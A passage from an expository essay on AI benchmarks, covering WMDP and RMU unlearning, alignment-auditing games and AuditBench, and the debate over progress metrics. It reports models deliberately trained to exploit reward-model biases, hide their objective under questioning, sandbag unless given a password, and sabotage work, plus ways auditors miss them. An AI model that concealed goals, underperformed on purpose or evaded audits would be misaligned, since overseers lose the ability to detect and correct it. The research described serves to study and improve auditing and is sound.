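Early results from small samples were also misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between clearing harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The R-Judge correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 among their first nine models. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 models, but several of their moderate correlations could still shift noticeably with a different set.

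Other recent results suggest that some kinds of safety don't increase with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take unsafe actions when they have the means, found almost no correlation (0.10) between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. Wang and colleagues found that models with more factual knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44) in fictional scenarios where they could resort to blackmail or leak information.

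"Safety" is also probably not one property that a single score could track. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation in models' results on eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. TruthfulQA belonged to a factor almost unrelated to how strictly models refused requests. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones that looked harmful, so training to raise one score can lower another.

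None of these studies repeated Ren and colleagues' calculation with the same benchmarks. They support checking a safety score against capability, but they don't show whether the 2024 figure for TruthfulQA holds for current models.

### WMDP

In 2024, governments and AI companies were already testing whether models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Most of these tests were private, which made it hard for outsiders to work on reducing these risks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost over $200,000 to develop.

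Because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous, the questions cover proxies, meaning knowledge that leads up to, is close to or is a component of the most dangerous information. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more experts searched the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive information, and lawyers reviewed the whole set under US export rules.

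Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues argue that a model near 25% probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine separate facts into a working plan. A low score is therefore better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, and only if the proxies are good.

The strong negative correlation in Ren and colleagues' table is almost built into this design. WMDP is a knowledge test that counts wrong answers as safe, and a general biology exam scored the same way would produce much the same figure. Several of WMDP's creators also worked on *Safetywashing*, which assessed the benchmark favourably. The negative correlation does have a practical benefit, because researchers can't improve a WMDP score by building a more capable model in the usual way and have to remove or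 suppress knowledge instead.

### Unlearning with RMU

Jailbreaks can work because a model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the knowledge to answer them. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge so that a jailbreak can't extract it. Li and colleagues released WMDP with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

As a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every piece of a word as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces activations that later layers can't use, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. It minimises a loss with two parts:

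L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is the average squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and a fixed target, a random direction multiplied by a large number. L_retain is the average squared distance between the new and original activations on ordinary text. The weight α sets how much L_retain counts relative to L_forget.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers and the target is (6, 8). A hazardous sentence starts at (1, 2), so the forget loss is 5² + 6², or 61. The retain loss is 0 because nothing has changed yet. After some training, the hazardous sentence has moved to (5, 7), which reduces the forget loss to 2. But an ordinary sentence has also moved, from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1), which raises the retain loss to 0.25. The total loss has dropped from 61 to 27 if α is 100, but it has risen to 252 if α is 1,000, in which case training would avoid that change.

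The hazardous text consisted of scientific papers and software documents, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. RMU's training did not use the WMDP questions, so the test was partly held out. But the biology material included the papers the experts had used to write their questions, so it was closer to the test than an arbitrary collection of papers.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU (general knowledge) |
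|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B with SCRUB, an earlier method | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B with RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% |

RMU brought scores on the hazardous questions close to guessing and lowered the MMLU average, a measure of general knowledge, by only one or two points. That average doesn't reflect how much the model lost of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and people defending computer systems need. Li and colleagues proposed giving approved users the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

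### What WMDP changed

Researchers had worked on unlearning since 2015, mainly for privacy, and had usually tried to erase particular records or facts. With WMDP, Li and colleagues gave them a different problem, removing a whole area of dangerous knowledge. They also supplied a public score, training text and a method to beat.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) follows that template closely. It tests a new unlearning method on WMDP, trains on the text that came with the benchmark, uses Wikipedia text to preserve general knowledge, and compares the result with RMU. One of its two models, Zephyr-7B, was also in the 2024 experiments. The new method lowers scores on hazardous knowledge further than RMU does and keeps slightly more general knowledge.

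One example can't show how many researchers WMDP attracted, but it is reasonable evidence that researchers kept working on the problem after the original paper. On the four checks, WMDP changed the choice of problem more clearly than the mix of methods, since RMU and its successors all fine-tune a finished model.

A method can also score well by hiding knowledge instead of removing it. Li and colleagues, who had changed only three layers of each model, wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Their own attempts to recover the answers mostly failed, but earlier work on image classifiers had already shown that inventors' tests of their own defences prove little. Later researchers often recovered knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed.

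### Filtering the training data

This made an older proposal more attractive, and researchers turned to filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Developers discard documents on the most dangerous subjects before pre-training. This leaves little to unlearn later, when the knowledge may be spread across billions of parameters.

Li and colleagues had considered filtering in 2024 and saw two drawbacks. The first is that an attacker who can fine-tune a model may be able to teach it the missing material, but this applies to unlearned models too. The second is that most people who use a model have no say in how its developer trained it. Unlearning has a real advantage here, because it can work on a model that already exists.

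Mistakes are also more expensive to fix with filtering than with unlearning. A developer that unlearns too much can return to the original model and try a different α, but if a filter removes too much ordinary virology, the developer may have to repeat pre-training, usually the most expensive stage. Filtering also makes it harder to carry out the plan to give approved users an unrestricted model, because the developer would have to train a second model or add the missing knowledge back. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool.

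WMDP can test a model regardless of how its developer tried to keep hazardous knowledge out, so researchers can use it to compare a filtered model with an unlearned one. If the filter worked, a low score is stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent from the filtered model than from the unlearned one.

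## Alignment auditing: models with planted faults

WMDP tests what a model knows, while an alignment audit looks for behaviour its developer didn't intend, such as flattering users or cheating on programming tasks. Some of this behaviour may appear only in unusual situations. The auditors often don't know what they are looking for. If they find nothing, they usually can't tell whether the model is fine or they missed the problem.

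In an auditing game, one team deliberately trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, a term geneticists use for species such as fruit flies. The first team knows the fault, so it can mark the others' answers and use their success rate to score their methods. Suppose eight of ten teams find the fault with a certain tool, and three of another ten find it without the tool. The tool probably helps, although a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the tool made no difference.

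### The 2025 Anthropic study

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers planted a fault based on a known weakness in chatbot training. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers by how much people would probably like them. Reward models make systematic mistakes, or biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit these instead of helping the user. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers invented 52 such biases, taught a version of Claude about them, and trained it to exploit them. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whatever the dish.

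*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training. The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents about the biases, then trained it to exploit them, and finally to hide its objective under questioning. They left a few biases out of the second stage to see whether the model would exploit those too. Sheshadri and colleagues' own version, built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, also exploited the omitted biases, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

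Four teams investigated Anthropic's model. The three that had its parameters and a sample of its training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Access probably made the difference, but because only one team had limited access, skill or luck could also explain the result.

Auditors searched the training data by meaning instead of by exact words, which led them to documents about the biases. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into components that people can often interpret, and found components that were active when the model was pursuing its objective.

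Another technique was to make the model write the user's next message in a conversation. The researchers had trained it to hide its objective when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote as the user, and it revealed the objective in 1.2% of samples. When auditors had it continue a third-person description of an assistant, it revealed the objective in 11.4%. Low rates like these can be enough, because an auditor can collect hundreds of samples.

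Both tricks almost completely failed on the rebuilt model, even though Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the same objective in it. A method's success can therefore depend on details of how the fault was hidden.

### A game the auditors lost

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. The red team, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained two of five models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these models still had the hidden abilities. The other three models were harmless, but the red team could give any of the five models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

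The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Guessing by coin flip would get 2.5 right on average, and one or none right 19% of the time. The result is good evidence that the auditors couldn't tell the sandbaggers from the harmless models, but not that their methods were worse than guessing.

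In the second phase, they found that training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could still use the technique.

Auditors did much better when nobody had trained the models to hide their faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human researcher working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone caught only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many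 of which contained milder misbehaviour. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

### Marks's proposal

Games with human auditors produce few results. As Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, people can't replay a game once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and there are too few experts for a large sample. Researchers can restart an AI agent from the same state as many times as they like. Anthropic's agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had developed the agent on the same game.

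*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposed making such win rates the field's measure of progress. Marks, a lead author on the 2025 study, thinks an auditing researcher's job should be to build tools that help agents win more often on a standard set of test models. People who design neural networks already have such a measure: how well a network predicts text. Alignment researchers often can't tell whether a project is working, newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few leading figures strongly influence what everyone else does.

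He gives the example of model diffing, finding the differences between two versions of a model. A researcher might now try a technique on a few models and check whether the results look plausible. Under his proposal, she would give the technique to an auditing agent and measure whether the agent succeeded more often, for instance at discovering that training on insecure computer code had made a model misbehave more generally.

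The proposal needs many good test models, and these take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that the model for the 2025 study took 8 to 12 person-months, about 30% of which probably went into developing and testing the method of training on made-up documents. He guessed that he could build another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 person-months. At that rate, 50 models would take about 6 to 12 person-years.

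He also listed flaws in the first game. Its training documents more or less stated the objective, so an auditor who found one would understand most of the problem at once. That made the game easier than a real audit, where nobody has written a description of the fault.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 test models, also built from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 faults in four versions each. Some faults, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others are much narrower. One model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation.

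The four versions combine two ways of planting a fault with two ways of hiding it. To plant a fault by demonstration, the researchers trained a model on 3,000 conversations that showed the faulty behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they used 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way.

When asked, many of the models then gave answers that revealed their faults. The researchers had another model rewrite these answers to remove the revealing parts. They trained the test models to imitate the rewritten answers and, for a stronger form of concealment, also penalised the original ones. When they announced AuditBench in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the stronger form reduced the share of test prompts that produced revealing answers from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% for models trained on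 demonstrations.

An AI agent plays the auditor. It chats with a test model, usually with one extra tool, and finishes with ten guesses. It wins if a language model judges that any of the ten matches the planted fault. This is generous, since nine false alarms cost the agent nothing. With each tool, it makes 16 attempts on every model, or 896 in total. These are some of the results:

| Tool | Attempts won |
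|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering a user. "With generated prompts" means that a second language model writes a varied set of inputs and runs them all. Without generated prompts, the top three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

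Honesty steering changes a model's activations to try to make its answers more honest. But the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of problem the tool-to-agent gap. A tool may produce good evidence when researchers test it alone but still not help an agent find the fault. For example, in a model that faked solutions to coding tasks, sparse autoencoders revealed components related to programming-contest problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

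The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models with weaker concealment and 82.6% on those with stronger concealment. Its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. On demonstration-trained models with stronger concealment, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

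This is probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault tends to produce similar text when it continues a document. A developer who doesn't know about a fault is unlikely to have trained the model on descriptions of it. The best tool's lead may therefore reflect how the researchers built half of the test models more than how useful the tool would be in a real audit.

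### Later tools

Other researchers soon tested new tools on these models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger suite of 682 models in eight categories to train a model to report its own faults. They trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on models with known planted behaviours so that each model would describe what it had learned. They then attached the adapter to models whose faults it had never been trained to describe.

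With the adapter, the agent succeeded in 59% of attempts on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next best tool in the same comparison. The current version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's real lead may be close to zero. Some of AuditBench's creators also worked on the adapter, so this early use of the benchmark is weaker evidence that it has attracted outsiders.

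The adapter's results on older games are more informative. On the rebuilt reward-model exploiter, it revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 when the model answered without it, but the answers never included the model's underlying objective. On the two sandbaggers from the UK game, 33.0% of responses included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that did not sandbag. Such claims are a useful warning sign, but false alarms are frequent enough that an auditor would need other evidence.

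*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests a new version of honesty steering, the lowest-scoring tool in the table above. The new version found the planted fault in about 83% to 91% of attempts on document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. AuditBench's low score therefore applies to one implementation and isn't a good reason to abandon honesty steering. The new figures cover only the easier half of the benchmark, so they can't be compared with the overall scores.

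### The argument over a progress score

In the comments under Marks's post, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with the proposal. He argued that the most important scientific advances introduce new concepts, and that no existing score can compare the new concepts with the old ones. He also argued that it is very hard to predict which problems an advance will solve. Before Darwin, predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would explain would have been about as hard as inventing the theory.

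Ngo thinks alignment is a problem largely because machine learning researchers tend to raise scores without explaining how their systems think. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, instead of optimising someone else's proxy. He also thinks their uncertainty about what to work on is appropriate in a confusing field, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misdirects people.

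Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real. He gave the example of physicists in 1945, who showed they understood the atom by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said Ngo hadn't shown that this one was bad. He also thought that Ngo's argument, if it worked, would count against proposing any concrete problem, with or without a metric.

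This narrows the disagreement considerably. Researchers can demonstrate an insight after the fact, as physicists did with the bomb, without everyone having spent years trying to improve the same score. Ngo worries about those years, much as Bourlard complained that speech researchers dropped new ideas because these initially raised the error rate. Marks's reply better explains how to validate an insight than how a field arrives at one.

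AuditBench has since given both of them some support. By measuring win rates, researchers discovered that a tool which surfaces good evidence doesn't necessarily help an auditor, as they might otherwise have kept assuming. But this discovery concerns tools and the agents that use them. It doesn't explain how a model comes to have a bad goal, which is closer to what Ngo wants researchers to understand.

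### Scores near 0% or 100%

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, objected that a given method would probably succeed almost always or almost never on a given test model. If so, raising an agent's win rate from 50% to 60% matters much less than finding a fault that every existing method misses, and then a method that reliably catches it. He thought building good test models was the hard and valuable part, and that the agents mattered much less. Marks agreed about the test models but replied that researchers can't use a score to track progress unless they can repeat the game, which requires agents.

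Some of AuditBench's results fit Roger's prediction. On one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. But with sparse autoencoders it succeeded in 8 of 16, so intermediate results also occur.

An average score can hide this pattern. Suppose one tool catches every case of flattery and no case of secret loyalty, while another does the opposite. If the test has equal numbers of each, both tools score 50%, but an auditor with both would catch every case. Petri's summaries had a milder version of this uneven effect. They lowered the agent's overall score, but raised its wins from 17 of 64 to 41 on a model that defers too much to users and reduced them from 60 to 37 on another fault.

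Roger's point also affects how far the scores can be trusted. If all 896 attempts with a tool were independent, a score of 58.0% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the tool instead always won or always lost on a given model, the 16 attempts on that model would be no more informative than one, and the standard error would be about 6.6 points. Testing every tool on the same models makes comparisons somewhat more precise than this, but the 4.8-point gap between the top two tools is still not strong evidence that the first is better.

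### Planted and natural faults

Ryan Greenblatt broadly supported Marks's proposal, but his largest concern was that the test models would differ too much from the misaligned models that worry him most. Current models conceal things poorly, so auditors can often expose them just by talking to them in enough different ways. He doesn't expect this to work on more capable systems. If he is right, researchers could spend years improving methods that will fail on those systems.

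Planting a fault can make it artificially easy or hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models could do so without writing out a plan that an auditor could read. A model that sandbagged without such training might have to reason about it first. It is therefore unknown whether tests on planted faults overstate or understate how well auditors would find natural ones, or by how much.

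Marks had raised the same problem in his post and suggested testing agents on faults already found in released models, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These faults would be realistic, but nobody has a complete list of a released model's faults. Researchers could check whether an agent finds the known ones, but they couldn't calculate what share of the total it finds. Planted faults give researchers a known set of answers to score agents against, which alignment research otherwise largely lacks.

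Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on both kinds of fault. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small fraction of the trainable parameters to change. Their idea is that a model which already has the behaviour in some hidden form needs less change to show it openly. They measure this with a ratio:

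R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p of the parameters) / (behaviour score after training all of them)

If a model scores 6 out of 10 after limited training and 8 after full training, R is 0.75. A model without the hidden behaviour might score 1 and 8, which gives 0.125.

The method separated seven AuditBench models from an unaltered model. Kane and colleagues had chosen models that clearly showed their planted behaviour, so this result doesn't predict how the method would do on the whole benchmark. They then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model whose responses sometimes include false claims of having run code. Nobody had planted this fault, and the researchers' ordinary test prompts did not reveal it. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large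 search had not found in the model.

This is encouraging evidence that a method that works on planted faults can also detect a natural one. An auditor can use it without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour, which is often the hardest part of an audit. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

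## What separated redirection from absorption

The eight cases differ in so many ways that almost any explanation has some support. Comparing them side by side makes it easier to see which explanations fail. TruthfulQA and WMDP have separate rows because they had different outcomes.

| Case | Incumbent method | Existing rival | Source of the right answers | Supplied besides a score | Who paid | Outcome |
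|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Expert rules | Hidden Markov models | Transcripts of read sentences | Shared recordings, a referee | DARPA | Redirected, then entrenched |
| ImageNet | Hand-designed features | Convolutional networks | Votes of online workers | 1.2 million training images | A university group | Redirected |
| CASP | Templates and physics-based methods | Co-evolution methods, weak at first | Unpublished experimental structures | Blind conditions | Laboratories that solved the structures | Redirected, with limited credit to CASP |
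| GLUE and SuperGLUE | A separate design for each task | Pre-trained networks | Labels in existing datasets | A common website for scoring | Mostly earlier projects | Slightly sped up a change, then absorbed |
| Adversarial robustness | Ordinary training | None at first | Original labels, plus a search for errors | A precise threat model | Many separate research groups | New problem, one surviving method |
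| ARC-AGI | Scaling | Program search | The puzzles' authors | Practice puzzles, winners' code | ARC Prize | Redirected entrants, absorbed by laboratories |
| TruthfulQA | Larger models of web text | Fine-tuning for other goals | Human judges | Little | Its creators | Mostly absorbed |
| WMDP | Training models to refuse | Unlearning, used for privacy | Subject experts | Hazardous text, a method to beat | Its creators | New problem |
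| Alignment auditing | Trying tools on a few models | Several competing tools | Faults the builders planted | Test models, an automated auditor | Anthropic and the UK government, among others | Too early to tell |

### Six candidate explanations

Six conditions may explain why some benchmarks redirected a field and others didn't. The entries below are judgements, and a reasonable reader could judge a few of them differently.

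| Case | Rival ready to win | Supplied data for a new method | Scaling the incumbent didn't help | Truth fixed outside the benchmark | Funder rewarded winner | Cheap to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ImageNet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| CASP | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | Yes | No | At first | No | No | Yes |
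| Adversarial robustness | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| ARC-AGI | Partly | No | At first | No | Yes | Yes |
| TruthfulQA | Partly | No | At first | Partly | No | Yes |
| WMDP | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alignment auditing | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | Partly |

In speech, vision and language, an undervalued rival method was ready to win, and the dominant method changed within a few years. CASP is the main exception. The networks that won in 2018 and 2020 did not exist when it began, and academics developed the co-evolution methods behind them while the contests were running. Where a rival was ready, less of the change can be credited to the benchmark, because the rival would probably have won soon anyway. GLUE is an extreme example, because BERT appeared only six months after it.

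ImageNet is the clearest case of a benchmark supplying the data that a new method needed. PASCAL VOC tested similar skills in the same years with about a hundredth as many training images, and its entrants kept their old methods. WMDP similarly supplied hazardous text for unlearning, on a smaller scale. But the data can also come from outside the benchmark. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and AlphaFold on a public archive that biologists had built for their own purposes.

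The failure of scaling does not fully explain why some benchmarks redirected research, because scaling also seemed to fail at the start of the cases that ended in absorption. Chollet had good reason to think in 2019 that bigger models would not solve ARC, and Lin and colleagues had measured larger models doing worse on TruthfulQA. Developers then changed how they trained general-purpose models, and scores on both benchmarks rose. With WMDP, the failure is built into the scoring, because a model that learns more biology gets a worse result. That is a stronger reason to predict that scaling will fail than a trend across a few model sizes.

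Independent ground truth mattered mostly for whether people believed a benchmark's results. Nobody at CASP could dispute an X-ray structure that the entrants had never seen. But ImageNet changed its field with labels that online workers had voted on, so a benchmark can redirect a field without independent ground truth.

Only DARPA and ARC Prize clearly rewarded winners with money, and the results were very different. DARPA funded a field that had little other money. The linguist Mark Liberman told Koch and Peterson that one colleague compared the formal evaluations to being back in first grade, but researchers went along with them. ARC Prize's money influenced the teams that entered its contest, but it could hardly influence companies that were already spending far more on reasoning models for other reasons.

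How easy a benchmark was to enter explains who took part better than whether they changed their methods. Almost anyone could fine-tune BERT for GLUE in an hour, which helped make GLUE popular and also made it easy to absorb into existing methods. The 1987 speech contest had only two entrants, but it helped change the field.

A field needs less to take up a new problem than to change its methods. To change methods, researchers seem to need a rival method that is nearly ready, along with the data and computing power to use it. They took up the problems of adversarial robustness and hazardous knowledge because existing models did badly, making the models bigger in the usual way didn't fix this, and a small group had the resources to try something.

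### Advice on getting a benchmark adopted

People who write advice for benchmark builders have mostly asked how to get a benchmark used. In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside start from the belief that anyone who wants to influence machine learning, or make a new subfield popular, has to define its metrics. Hendrycks had helped to build several widely used benchmarks, including MMLU. They recommend:

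- a single headline number, even if the parts of the test are quite different;
- a metric the field already uses, with a clear floor and ceiling;
- enough test items to detect a gain of 1%, which usually means at least a few thousand;
- a low starting score, so that researchers can see there is a problem to work on;
- good software, and no need for people to judge the answers;
- a simple baseline and a modified method that beats it, to show that progress is possible;
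- a test that doesn't need frequent updates, so that scores stay comparable.

They think a serious weakness in any one of these areas can stop a benchmark from having any influence, because the factors multiply. For example, a benchmark with an 80% chance of meeting each of seven independent requirements has only a 21% chance of meeting them all.

The advice on test size slightly underestimates how many items a test needs. If we treat two systems' scores as independent, it takes about 6,600 items to distinguish 90% from 91% at the usual 95% level, and about 19,000 to distinguish 50% from 51%. Fewer are enough when both systems answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

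WMDP follows the list closely, with thousands of questions, an ordinary accuracy score, a clear floor and a method that beats the earlier ones. CASP departs from much of it. A typical recent round has only about a hundred new targets, the tasks change, and each answer takes months or years of laboratory work. CASP could continue despite this because its community already existed and badly wanted the problem solved, an advantage that someone trying to create a new community can't rely on.

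Most of these features also help the incumbent method. A standard metric and good software let researchers run the system they already have. A test that stays the same for years rewards tuning, which Bourlard complained about in speech recognition. Benchmark builders have to use an existing method to show that progress is possible, so they tend to favor problems that current methods can partly solve. The low starting score is the exception, because it shows that the incumbent is doing badly and leaves a rival room for a large gain.

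Hendrycks and Woodside's advice is consistent with this, because they mainly want to draw researchers to new problems, and familiar methods make a new problem easier to take up. A benchmark meant to change the methods would have to be somewhat less convenient. McCarthy's proposal to limit computation in chess tournaments is one example. ARC-AGI-3's penalty for wasted actions is another, although it didn't stop a general-purpose model from doing well.

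### Fewer datasets

Hendrycks and Woodside also claim that the most used benchmarks are the most likely to be used again. Koch, Denton and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). They examined which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020, based on Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and datasets. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition.

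For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality. With a correction for small samples, it is

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

where n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is how often papers used dataset i, x̄ is the average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of datasets. G is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, which papers used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The differences add up to 360, and 360 divided by 2 × 4 × 3 × 25 is 0.60.

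The median task in 2020 also had a coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the four-dataset example, a rise of that size would take the most-used dataset from about 62 uses in 100 to 70. The change was smaller in language processing, where whether it was a rise or a fall depended on how they set up the statistical model.

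A shortage of datasets doesn't explain this. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task. Yet in more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of dataset uses involved data borrowed from another task. Researchers made suitable datasets but often used more famous ones. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind over half of all uses, or seven if the count includes the CIFAR image datasets.

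In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch suggested that authors may know of a more appropriate dataset but choose a recognised one so that others will take their paper seriously. He also stressed that the study had not tested whether concentration distorts progress. Nor did it measure methods, and many groups can try different methods on the same dataset. The study is therefore good evidence that popular benchmarks attract further use, but only indirect evidence of entrenchment.

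### The monoculture thesis

Koch and Peterson looked at methods directly by searching about 90,000 papers, published in 14 leading AI venues from 1993 to 2018, for keywords related to five approaches. They then estimated how many papers on each approach appeared over time. The number of deep learning papers began rising sharply in 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

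This is milder than the usual story that the older methods collapsed. The whole field was growing quickly, so a method with a steady number of papers lost share. If a method has 200 papers a year while the field grows from 2,000 to 8,000, its share falls from 10% to 2.5% without anyone abandoning it. The results are therefore at least as consistent with newcomers choosing deep learning as with researchers giving up other approaches. Keywords are also a rough guide to what a paper is about.

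Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, a research community organised around one approach and one measure of success. They argue that benchmarks made predictive accuracy matter more than whether a method was simple, efficient or easy to explain. Once larger networks reliably raised accuracy, the safest way to get a paper published was to start from the best existing network and improve it slightly. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, while intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

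Scaling also moved power to companies that could afford it. Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, while the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research. In a later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, they describe benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded what large networks did best, and the networks were so hard to understand that researchers had little else to judge them by.

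Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks alone did not create a monoculture. From 1987 to about 2012, researchers relied heavily on benchmarks but still used decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks, all of which were reasonably competitive. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to limited data and computing power, and partly to journals and theories that emphasized things other than final accuracy. For example, papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so favor methods that need little data. Tables of final accuracy later largely replaced these plots. Benchmarks therefore seem to have produced a monoculture only after one method could turn money into accuracy much more reliably than the others.

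### Saturation and SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark that saturates quickly has less time to change anything. Akhtar and colleagues classified 29 of their 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Their index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. A small gap gives an index near 1, and they count 0.7 or more as high.

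The total of 29 depends heavily on the formula used for the standard error. Suppose the best system scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 1,000 questions. The paper's cautious formula treats the 1,000 questions as about 32 and gives an index of 0.94, which is very high. The ordinary formula gives 0.13, which is low. In the paper's own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category under both formulas. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92.

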